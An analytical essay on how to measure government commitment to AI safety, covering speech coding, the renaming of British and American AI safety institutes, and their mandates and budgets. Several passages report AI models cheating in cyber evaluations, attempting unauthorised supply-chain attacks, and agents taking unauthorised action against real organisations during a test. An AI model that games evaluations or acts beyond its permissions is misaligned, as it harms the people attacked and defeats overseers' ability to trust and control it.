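Near the start of *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, the subject that had given an earlier summit its name, but about AI opportunity. The right code is "rejecting" because he was setting safety aside, though a coder who noticed only the reference to the earlier summit would choose "naming". "Rejecting" also fits his remark in *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* that the AI future will not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

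The Daily Signal reported that he also said this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window". Commentators who leave out this qualifying use make him sound more absolute than he was. These three uses alone give a rate of 1.3 per 1,000 words for his 2,364-word speech, and none of them is an endorsement.

One of Kratsios's four uses of "safety" is naming and the other three are rejecting, including his claim that people obsessed with risk increase the danger of tyranny "in the name of safety". All four are about AI safety, so the dictionary's precision is perfect, and checking the hits for relevance would not reveal that most of them reject it. He did call for policies that protect children and safeguard workers, which a coder reading the whole speech might mark as endorsing safety even though they don't use the word.

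All nine of Sunak's uses are endorsing. Four are in the names of the summit and the institute, but he was announcing or promoting both. His reservations appear elsewhere, as when he said that extinction was not a risk people needed to lose sleep over. With $E$ endorsing uses, $R$ rejecting uses and $n$ words, a net rate is

$$r_{\text{net}} = 1000 \times \frac{E - R}{n}$$

This gives a net rate of +4.1 for Sunak and −1.7 for Kratsios, a much clearer contrast than 4.1 against 2.2. Analysts should also publish $E$ and $R$, because a speaker who endorses safety five times and rejects it five times has the same net rate as one who never mentions it.

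Coders also need to record which harm the speaker means. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (February 2025), Kyle said that the AI Safety Institute's scientists were not deciding what counted as bias or discrimination, then listed weapons, cyberattacks and threats to human control as the risks they were studying. He rejected one kind of safety work and endorsed another in the same passage. Sunak had said in 2023 that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. As with any hand-coding, two people should code such passages.

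Software that scores tone is no substitute for reading the speeches. Roll Call's page for Vance's speech gives automatic scores for each passage, including some based on Loughran and McDonald's finance word list and the Harvard list they criticised. The passage in which he sets AI safety aside scores "Very Positive" on both lists, probably because he was also thanking people and talking about opportunity. A program that sorts passages by policy subject filed it under education.

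### Change of speaker or change of mind

The average rate for a government can fall because its ministers changed their language or because new ministers replaced them. If the ministers who stay keep the same share of the words spoken, the change in the average rate $R$ splits into

$$\Delta R = \sum_{\text{stayed}} s_i\,(r_{i2} - r_{i1}) \;+\; \sum_{\text{joined}} s_i\, r_{i2} \;-\; \sum_{\text{left}} s_i\, r_{i1}$$

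where $s_i$ is minister $i$'s share of the words and $r_{i1}$ and $r_{i2}$ are the minister's rates in the earlier and later periods. In an invented government, two ministers each speak half the words, one at a rate of 6 and the other at 2, so the average is 4. The first leaves, the newcomer speaks at a rate of 1, and the one who stayed rises to 3. The average drops to 2. Replacement accounts for −2.5 and the remaining minister for +0.5, so the only person whose language the analyst can follow has moved in the opposite direction from the government.

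Comparing British speeches over time mostly means comparing different ministers. Labour replaced Sunak's government in 2024, Kendall succeeded Kyle in 2025, and ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported that the post of technology secretary disappeared in Burnham's reshuffle. A fall in safety language between Sunak and Kyle could come from the party, the person or the occasion. Narayan's speeches are a better test because he held the AI brief before and after the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems.

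Narayan had talked about loss of control before then. When asked in December 2025 about AI that evades human oversight, he replied that models behaving in unintended ways could pose novel risks (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). He gave an almost identical answer to the question about defining loss of control, saying that "many experts" took the possibility seriously (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Officials usually draft such answers, and the similar wording suggests a stock paragraph. It attributes the worry to experts and doesn't give the minister's own view.

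In a February speech to start-up founders, Narayan asked whether machines serve people, and his main answer was that Britain needed to own more technology companies (Narayan, 2026, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*). In October he said "we must build machines that serve us", but this time he was talking about keeping human beings in charge of technology. He told AI companies to listen when their scientists warned of severe dangers, and not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

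Narayan's October promise to legislate "wherever necessary" contrasts more clearly with his answer in January, when a member of Parliament asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that might help people build weapons of mass destruction. He answered that AI should be regulated at the point of use. By April, he was writing that this applied to the "vast majority" of AI systems, which left room for exceptions. That small change came before the summer and may reflect only a different stock paragraph.

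His language therefore shifted towards safety. It is much harder to say why, because several other things had changed too. Burnham became prime minister in the same month as the first of the incidents and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. Narayan's audience was also different, having changed from founders to people gathered for an announcement about cyber defences.

An endorsement can also commit the speaker to very little. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI and society, told ITPro that the October announcement was full of measures to be "considered", "explored" or "looked at", with no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Coders could record whether an endorsing passage contains a duty, a date or a sum of money.

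Burnham's own language is harder to compare because he had said little about AI by July, according to The Straits Times. In November he warned of "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build themselves without human control, and said that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Prime Minister's Office linked the warning to recent conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. Burnham also cited an attack on the benefits department that he suspected AI tools had enabled. The summer's incidents are therefore not the only possible reason his language changed.

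There is less evidence for the United States. Kratsios's speech is an imperfect guide to American policy, because he said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and the government then endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington might support voluntary, non-binding cooperation. The White House official who objected to France's G7 plan in October 2026 worried about bureaucracy, as Kratsios had in February, but one official's remark to reporters is not enough to show whether American language changed after the summer. A speech by Vance or Kratsios at the Geneva summit in 2027 would allow a fair comparison, with the same speaker at the same kind of event.

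## What changes when a government renames its AI safety institute?

In his Munich speech on 14 February 2025, Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 3 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which these bodies cooperate with foreign counterparts, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All three new names drop the word "safety". This does not prove demotion, though commentators often cite it as proof, because a public body can keep doing the same work under a new name or stop doing it without changing its name. To find out whether the work changed, an analyst has to compare the old and new tasks and then look at what the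 body produced.

### Comparing mandates by function

A mandate is the official statement of what a public body is meant to do. The analyst splits the old and new versions into tasks, each made up of an activity and the harm it concerns, such as testing models for their ability to help build weapons. She marks a task as kept if the body still does the same thing about the same harm, whatever officials now call it. She marks it as dropped if the new mandate rules it out or if a document as detailed as the old one omits it.

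The condition about detail matters because the AI Security Institute describes its mission on GOV.UK in only two short sentences, about understanding the risks of advanced AI and testing ways to reduce them. Anyone who compared those sentences with the founding document would mark almost every task as dropped.

That founding document is the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which ministers presented to Parliament in November 2023. The best match is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, three months after the renaming.

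| Function | Founding document, Nov 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Evaluations before and after release | The same | Kept |
| Loss of control | Deception, self-replication, resisting human intervention | "Autonomous systems", including control and alignment | Kept |
| Bias | Biased outputs, systemic discrimination | Not among the six risk areas | Dropped |
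| Other societal harm | Manipulation, psychological harm, effects on democracy | Human influence; overreliance on AI; disruption to jobs | Kept |
| Standards | Promoting standards and best practice in evaluation | The same, with international protocols | Kept |
| National security | Help from defence and security experts | The same, with more named partners | Kept |
| Crime | Cybercrime only | Cybercrime, fraud and other offences | Added to |
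| Help for industry | Sharing findings with developers | "Independent technical partner to labs" | Kept |

Bias is the only task that was clearly dropped, and this is visible only because bias has its own row in the table. In 2023 officials listed biased outputs under "societal impacts", with manipulation and harm to democracy. A coder who used that grouping would mark the whole category as kept and miss the one task that ministers had explicitly ruled out. The analyst should therefore code at the finest level that either document uses.

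The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that announced the new name, also ruled out a focus on freedom of speech. The founding document never mentions it. The closest topics it covers are disinformation campaigns and "filter bubble" effects, so ministers were mostly ruling out a task that the institute did not have. They may have had an American audience in mind, since Vance had spoken in Paris three days earlier.

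### How much of the British change was substitution

The new name looks odd beside the definitions in the founding document, which would make an "AI Security Institute" a small cybersecurity unit. The document defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, such as the theft of a model.

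Kyle (2025), a minister, told the chair of a Commons committee that the institute's new name "better reflects" its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In 2023 the government would have called all of these safety issues, so the change mostly replaced the word "safety" with "security".

Loss of control is the harder case because it can happen without an attacker or a criminal. The press release doesn't mention it, so a coder who read nothing else would mark it as dropped. But Kyle told Parliament in a written statement on 24 February that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with this (republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute still appeared concerned about safety in May, when its alignment team wrote that no known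 technical fix was reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence (AI Security Institute).

The government described the change inconsistently. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", but officials announced in the same release that the institute would have a new criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and that its work would exclude bias. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. The institute's first technical report, in May 2024, partly supports this claim. It covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and the strength of safeguards, but not bias.

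Critics thought the remit had become narrower or more military. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. Only the claim about bias is correct. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military and national security uses of frontier AI. The partnership is real, but officials described its purpose as assessing the risks of frontier models, and the institute's founding document had already promised to draw on defence expertise.

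An OECD analyst's entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. It attributes the new name to a "broader mandate" covering both safety and security, but the founding document had already put both in scope. The entry also dates the change to January 2025, a month too early.

### What the British institute produced

A government can keep a task in an institute's mandate but stop doing it, so the mandate needs checking against output. The AI Security Institute lists its blog posts in *Updates on AISI's work*, which had 97 entries on 17 November 2026. Some entries have no date, but the list is in chronological order, so it is clear whether each was published before or after the renaming.

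| Blog posts | 5 Feb 2024 to 13 Feb 2025 | 14 Feb 2025 to 17 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 25 | 72 |
| Per month | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| "Safety" in the title | 6 (24%) | 4 (6%) |
| About models evading control, or ways to prevent it | 1 (4%) | 18 (25%) |
| Bias in the title or summary | 0 | 0 |

The word "safety" became rare in the titles, while posts about the work most closely associated with it increased from one to 18. An analyst who only counted words in the titles would wrongly conclude that this work had collapsed, because the growth is visible only in the summaries.

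Deciding which posts are about control takes some judgement, and another coder might count one or two more or fewer. The list also omits research papers that never got a blog post. The new name probably explains little of the growth, because models became much better at acting on their own over this period and the institute had more people to study them.

The row for bias suggests that ministers ruled out work the institute had hardly begun, at least judging by its blog. But the institute kept studying other harms to society. Since the renaming it has published studies that few people would call security research, on how well chatbots inform voters, how AI persuades people, how the phrasing of questions makes chatbots flatter their users, and how much AI speeds up office work.

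In 2026 the institute published cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. In July it reported that models had cheated in every cyber capability evaluation it ran. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust.

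AI agents also took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's own routine cyber evaluations. The institute disclosed this, tightened the security of its tests, and in October published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. This work is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain's institute became a crime unit.

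Outside research grew too. The Alignment Project, a fund that the AI Security Institute runs with partners, announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, and Narayan told Parliament in March that it would distribute up to £27 million. Its call for proposals, *Our priority research areas*, still refers to "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems".

Staff numbers rose, though the figures aren't quite comparable. The institute reported a technical team of more than 30 researchers in May 2024. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, which may include engineers who are not researchers. Neither date is close enough to the renaming in February 2025 to show whether hiring sped up or slowed down afterward.

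The institute depends on companies for access to their models, and that access also continued. It had tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024, jointly with its American counterpart. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft in May 2026, covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. The agreement with Anthropic that ministers announced alongside the new name was negotiated by the government's Sovereign AI unit and was mainly about using AI in public services and science, so it would be a mistake to count it as a testing agreement.

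In July 2026 Burnham's government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the public sector, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. When ministers founded the institute in 2023, they deliberately left the search for public-sector uses of AI with the science department. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, but also to the officials whose job is AI adoption. The move could matter more than the new name did. The posts on Astra and on the institute's own incident don't suggest that anyone has softened its findings so far.

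### The international network

Britain also coordinates the renamed network. Ten members, including the European Commission, launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, after an agreement at the Seoul summit. The members described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, and hoped for a new phase of cooperation on it (International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024)).

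The network's members agreed in San Diego in early December 2025 to change the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The press release uses "safety" only in the network's old name and never uses "risk". It justifies the work mainly by the need for public trust, which it calls vital to adoption. MLex mentioned the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described a change of mandate as well as name.

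The network's new name replaced "safety" with "measurement" rather than "security". "Measurement" is a neutral word, since a test showing that a model can find software flaws might be a warning to a government and an advertisement to a customer. On paper, the network's purpose became narrower, because its members no longer said what the measuring was meant to prevent.

The network's work seems to have changed less. It has the same ten members, who published points of consensus on evaluation in February 2026 and met again in Seoul in July, when they issued a document on best practice (the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*). One would expect a network of safety institutes to develop shared ways to test models. But a few technical documents are weak evidence, and they wouldn't show whether the members had quietly decided not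 to start a safety project.

The old name had also become inaccurate, because the British and American members were no longer called safety institutes. Dropping "safety" may have made it easier for the United States to remain a member. The word is still used elsewhere. In May 2026, Britain signed an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

### The American centre

Lutnick's change went further than Kyle's. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the old institute as an office for understanding the risks inherent to AI systems and advising on how to reduce them. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the renamed institute. Because Nextgov's description is general, it is easier to tell what the government added than what it dropped.

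| Function | Old institute | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Tests before release, some with Britain | Voluntary agreements and evaluations | Kept |
| Standards | Guidance on reducing risks | Guidelines on security; help with voluntary standards | Kept, but narrower |
| National security | Part of a general remit on risk | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Kept, now the main subject |
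| Loss of control | Part of a general remit on risk | Not named | Probably dropped |
| Bias and societal harm | Possibly part of the general remit | Not named | Unclear |
| Rival countries' AI | Not named | Testing for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Help for industry | Voluntary cooperation | Main contact for companies; opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation | Added to |

The last row has no equivalent in Britain. Lutnick gave a body that tests companies' products the job of defending those companies against other governments' rules. The two roles could conflict, for example if the centre found a weakness that a foreign regulator wanted to act on.

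Lutnick also told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". In June 2025 that phrase probably excluded loss of control, which many officials still regarded as speculative. After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, it would arguably include loss of control. An analyst who codes loss of control as dropped should therefore check whether the centre later took it up under the same mandate.

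Lutnick explained the change by saying that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported a shift towards national security and deregulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was more positive. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported the group's view that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name.

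For about a year the centre's output supported the optimists. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the centre had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let it test models before release, often with some safeguards removed, and in classified settings. They built on earlier partnerships that officials had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. In July it published a joint assessment with Britain of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

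The centre's situation has since become much worse. According to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. Some staff have left, though the Associated Press gives no number.

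An outsider can't distinguish a centre that tests models in secret from one that has stopped testing them. The number of published evaluations would fall sharply in either case. Some secrecy is reasonable when tests concern weapons. The British institute also withholds part of its work, but it still publishes results for named models.

### After the autumn 2026 measures

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, except in statutory documents (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). By 12 October the centre had a second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, presumably because of the order. This second renaming does little more than replace one term with the other, and is not evidence that safety gained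 or lost emphasis.

The change means that a search for "AI safety" in American documents will return fewer results from October 2026 onwards, even if officials write about the subject as much as before. The dictionary needs to include "SI" and "super intelligence" alongside the old term, which statutes will go on using.

The other measures affect what the centre does. On the day of the order, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising internal controls and independent outside evaluators. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards. The centre's main work was testing models, and Lutnick had also asked it, among other tasks, to help industry write voluntary standards. The accord doesn't take either task away, but it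 lets companies meet their promises without the centre.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon technology official and the head of the government's personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

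A week later The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gave the official explanation, that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Kratsios had told the New Delhi summit that a focus on safety entrenches incumbents, which makes him an awkward choice to supervise safety tests.

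Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had already begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both are possible, and the British institute kept publishing after it moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

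The American case therefore involved more than replacing one term with another. The June 2025 mandate gave the centre a narrower role in safety and a broader one in commerce, but testing continued. The later loss of leaders and published results probably did more damage than either new name. If the centre starts publishing again, its reports can be compared with British reports on the same models, and the two bodies' joint work on Kimi K3 would make this fairly easy. The critics would have a stronger case if the American findings were consistently milder or left out whole categories of test.

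## Does government spending follow the words?

Britain's spending plans have moved in roughly the same direction as its ministers' words. After ministers turned to growth in January 2025, they planned slightly less money each year for the AI Security Institute. In October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, they promised the institute much more. These are only plans, though, and finding out what a government has actually spent on AI safety takes some work.

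### Why counting words fails in a budget

Until July 2026 the institute was a directorate inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its £66 million was part of a larger line in the capital budget that DSIT put to Parliament for 2025–26. That budget came to £14.7 billion, divided into broad lines. One of them, "Other costs", was worth £640 million, nearly ten times the institute's budget. The Information Commissioner's Office had its own line for only £2.9 million because it is a separate body.

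Annual reports are no better. DSIT (2026) uses the word "safety" five times in the ministerial and official statements, list of outcomes and risk tables that open its latest report. Three of these uses concern online safety, one concerns staff wellbeing and one concerns AI. The institute gets two sentences under the outcome "technology you can trust", and the only indicator for that outcome is how many adults come across harmful content online. None of this text would show whether ministers had doubled or halved the institute's budget.

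### From announcement to money spent

In a Spending Review, the British Treasury sets each department's totals for several years. The department divides its total among programmes, then asks Parliament for each year's money in a Main Estimate, which it revises late in the year in a Supplementary Estimate. After the year ends, it publishes accounts showing the outturn, the amount it spent, and the National Audit Office checks them. An analyst should record which document each figure came from, since the figures can differ widely.

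For example, the 2025–26 budget for the National Measurement System, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, was £204 million in the Main Estimate, £136.5 million in DSIT's later Supplementary Estimate, and £130 million in a table of research allocations. The documents probably cover slightly different things. All three listed £184 million, to the nearest million, for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate body that funds high-risk research. The institute's budget is more likely to vary between documents, as the National Measurement System's does, because the department can move money around internally.

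Departments also sometimes spend less than they are allocated. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that the department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year, more than ten times the institute's budget for the following year. The institute itself may not have underspent, but its allocation does not prove how much it spent.

Announcements are even weaker evidence. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had promised for AI and supercomputing, saying the money had never been budgeted. Comparing those promises with the safety institute's funding would have greatly overstated how much more the Conservatives spent on computing than on safety.

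Parliamentary answers can show what happened to a single programme's money, because members can ask about it directly. One member asked how much had been allocated from a £10 million fund, announced in February 2024, to improve regulators' AI skills. Officials were still designing a way to allocate it, according to the answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. In January 2026 the UK government mentioned a £3.6 million AI Capability Fund for regulators but did not say whether it came out of the £10 million.

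Ministers do not always give the figure that MPs want. Matt Hancock, a former health secretary, asked about planned spending on AI and four other technologies in the coming financial year, but the headline figure in PublicTechnology's *Government has spent £2.5bn on AI in past decade* (2023) was a total for past years. When Alan Mak asked in February 2025 for the budget of UK Sovereign AI, a scheme to back British AI companies, the reply in Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Mak* began with a remark that AI was advancing at an extraordinary pace.

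Reorganisations make spending figures hard to compare across years. Burnham moved the institute to the centre of government, while the Sovereign AI Unit went to a new business department, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Safety and growth spending that used to be in one department's accounts will now be in two. When officials moved some cyber work into DSIT in 2025, they restated the previous year's outturn to match. Analysts should look for a similar restatement before comparing the institute's spending in 2025–26 with later years.

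### The British institute's money

| Date | Sum | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100m for the taskforce that became the institute | No single year | Announced |
| January 2025 | None; funding to be confirmed in Spending Reviews | – | Promised |
| Spring 2025 | £66m | 2025–26 | Allocated |
| June 2025 | £240m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Settled in the Spending Review |
| October 2025 | £60m a year | The same four years | The £240m, split by year |
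| October 2026 | £120m extra | None given beside the figure | Announced |

All the sums in the table are what ministers planned to spend. They are useful evidence about priorities, but they do not show what the institute cost.

By 2025–26, annual funding had fallen by a third if the £100 million was for a single year, or risen by about a third if it covered two. When ministers turned the taskforce into the institute in November 2023, they promised to keep its funding at the 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as it could show a need for the money. So even at the height of concern about AI safety, they were offering a flat budget.

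The £240 million can make funding look larger than it was because it is a four-year total. It comes to £60 million a year, 9 per cent less than the £66 million that DSIT had allocated for 2025–26. DSIT still listed it in a press release titled *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. The Press Association report *UK government confirms £55 billion boost for science and tech R&D* (Shead, 2025) described the institute's money as part of "a further boost". It also used the name "AI Safety Institute", eight months after Kyle had dropped it.

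The yearly spending plans that DSIT (2025) published in October 2025 allow the institute's budget to be compared with those of other science programmes. Seven of the nine lines in the table are higher in 2029–30 than in 2025–26, and ARIA's budget more than doubles, from £184 million to £400 million. Only the institute's budget and Britain's contribution to European research programmes fall. Officials expected the European contribution to cost less as a temporary guarantee scheme wound down.

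Inflation makes the fall larger. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025–26, a fall of 16 per cent from the £66 million. Over the same period the department's total research budget was due to grow in real terms.

The figures may overstate the cut. Officials described the institute's money as enough "to maintain current operations", so the £66 million may have included one-off costs. They also warned that the yearly figures were only a guide. They left about £3.1 billion of the four-year research budget out of the table, as the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) noted, and some of that could have gone to the institute. Partners also help pay for the institute's alignment fund. Still, going by the plans published in October 2025, the claim that Britain was demoting AI safety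 was correct about funding, though the cut was small and the institute kept growing.

A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget, promised the institute an additional £120 million. If the government spreads that evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, about 50 per cent more than in 2025–26, or about 40 per cent more after inflation by 2029–30. If it spreads the money over five years, the institute will have £84 million a year, a cash rise of 27 per cent. Either would more than reverse the planned cut.

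### Which money counts as safety money?

The £120 million was part of a larger package. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade body, put the total for AI at more than £700 million, including at least £415 million for "AI security". These figures make it look as though the government spent more than half its new AI money on safety. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, did call the plans an expansion of AI safety funding and linked them to the summer's incidents.

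But much of the £415 million will pay for using AI to protect people from other things. A new biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, and a £70 million centre will use AI tools to find weaknesses in computer systems. Some of those threats will come from people using AI, so it would be wrong to exclude the money altogether. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go rogue. This is plainly AI safety work, though the unit's name doesn't include the word "safety".

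Governments that give foreign aid have struggled with the same problem for decades. Members of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, the main group of donor countries, tag aid projects with "Rio markers", named after the environmental treaties of the 1992 Rio summit. For an objective such as cutting emissions, an official gives a project 2 if the objective is principal, meaning that the project would not have gone ahead without it, 1 if it is significant but secondary, and 0 if it isn't an objective.

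The score applies to the whole project. If a donor spends £50 million on a road and adds better drainage because of heavier rain, the project might score 1 for climate adaptation. A careless analyst would then count the full £50 million as climate spending. The OECD has warned that the markers do not measure exact amounts, and the European Commission counts only 40 per cent of the money in projects that score 1.

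Officials also choose the scores, and they have reasons to be generous. Axel Michaelowa and Katharina Michaelowa (2011), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, checked donors' labels against project descriptions. They found that many projects that governments had labelled as climate aid had little to do with climate, and argued that domestic politics helped explain the mislabelling.

The same scoring can be tried on Britain's package, though other coders might choose different scores.

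| Item | Sum | Score | Counted in full | Counted at 40% if scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | 2 | £120m | £120m |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | 2 | £40m | £40m |
| Biosecurity | £165m | 1 | £165m | £66m |
| Centre for finding vulnerabilities | £70m | 1 | £70m | £28m |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | 1 | £60m | £24m |
| Total | £455m | | £455m | £278m |

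Counting only the items that score 2 gives £160 million. The government could therefore claim nearly three times that much safety spending without giving a false figure. The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but these are a gift from the companies, presumably valued at their own prices, and don't belong in a total of public spending.

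### Level and share

Safety spending can rise while its share of AI spending falls. In an invented example, a government spends £60 million on AI safety and £240 million on computing and adoption. Three years later it spends £90 million and £810 million.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | £60m | £90m |
| Computing and adoption | £240m | £810m |
| Total | £300m | £900m |
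| Safety's share | 20% | 10% |
| Safety in year 1 prices, after 8% inflation | £60m | £83m |

Safety spending rises by 50 per cent in cash and 39 per cent in real terms, yet its share halves. If $g_S$ is the growth in safety spending and $g_T$ the growth in the total, then

$$\frac{\text{share}_2}{\text{share}_1} = \frac{1+g_S}{1+g_T} = \frac{1.5}{3} = 0.5$$

Inflation affects both halves of the fraction equally, so it drops out. Only 5 per cent of the additional £600 million went to safety.

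The rise in the institute's funding is evidence against a cut in financial support for safety. Its falling share of AI spending suggests that safety has become a lower priority, but share is a crude measure of priority because supercomputers are expensive whatever ministers think of safety, while the institute mostly needs skilled people. Some of the computing money also pays for safety research, since ministers promised the institute priority access to the national AI Research Resource when they founded it.

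For Britain, the share depends heavily on what the total includes. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute's £240 million as part of £2 billion to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which makes its share 12 per cent. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers the same four years and includes a fund for AI adoption in the public sector. But Starmer wrote in the January 2026 progress report that the government had committed £2 billion to expanding computing capacity. The two sums may be the same money or may only overlap, so adding them would probably count a lot of computing twice.

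The institute's share would fall to about 8 per cent if the total also included the £750 million Edinburgh supercomputer and the £187 million TechFirst skills programme, assuming neither is already in the £2 billion. The government has also promised up to £137 million for AI in scientific research, according to its *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The £100 million in its *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* is part of the Sovereign AI programme, so it may come out of the "up to £500 million" that ministers had already announced.

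In March 2023 the Conservatives promised £900 million for computing, and a month later they announced the £100 million taskforce. Safety's share of the combined total was 10 per cent, close to its 12 per cent share in 2025. Announced funding therefore shows little sign that safety lost priority between 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit, and the Labour government's first Spending Review.

The plans for 2026–27 do show a fall in both the level and the share of the institute's funding, which supports the demotion claim for that year. DSIT asked Parliament for an extra £150.3 million for its Digital Economy Unit, mainly to expand the AI Research Resource and invest in Sovereign AI. That increase alone was two and a half times the institute's planned budget, which was falling. The October 2026 package is evidence against the claim, because £120 million of its £700 million, about 17 per cent,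 is for the institute.

### The United States and Canada

The American institute was much smaller. Congress's spending package for the 2024 fiscal year allowed up to $10 million to set it up, and managers at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could spend less. Analysts also have to separate what Congress provides from what a president requests, because a budget request is only a proposal.

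In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for military uses of AI. A single contract could be worth 20 times the institute's 2024 allowance. The comparison shows how little a government can spend on testing models, but without figures for what the centre later spent, we can't tell whether American safety spending fell after Trump returned to office.

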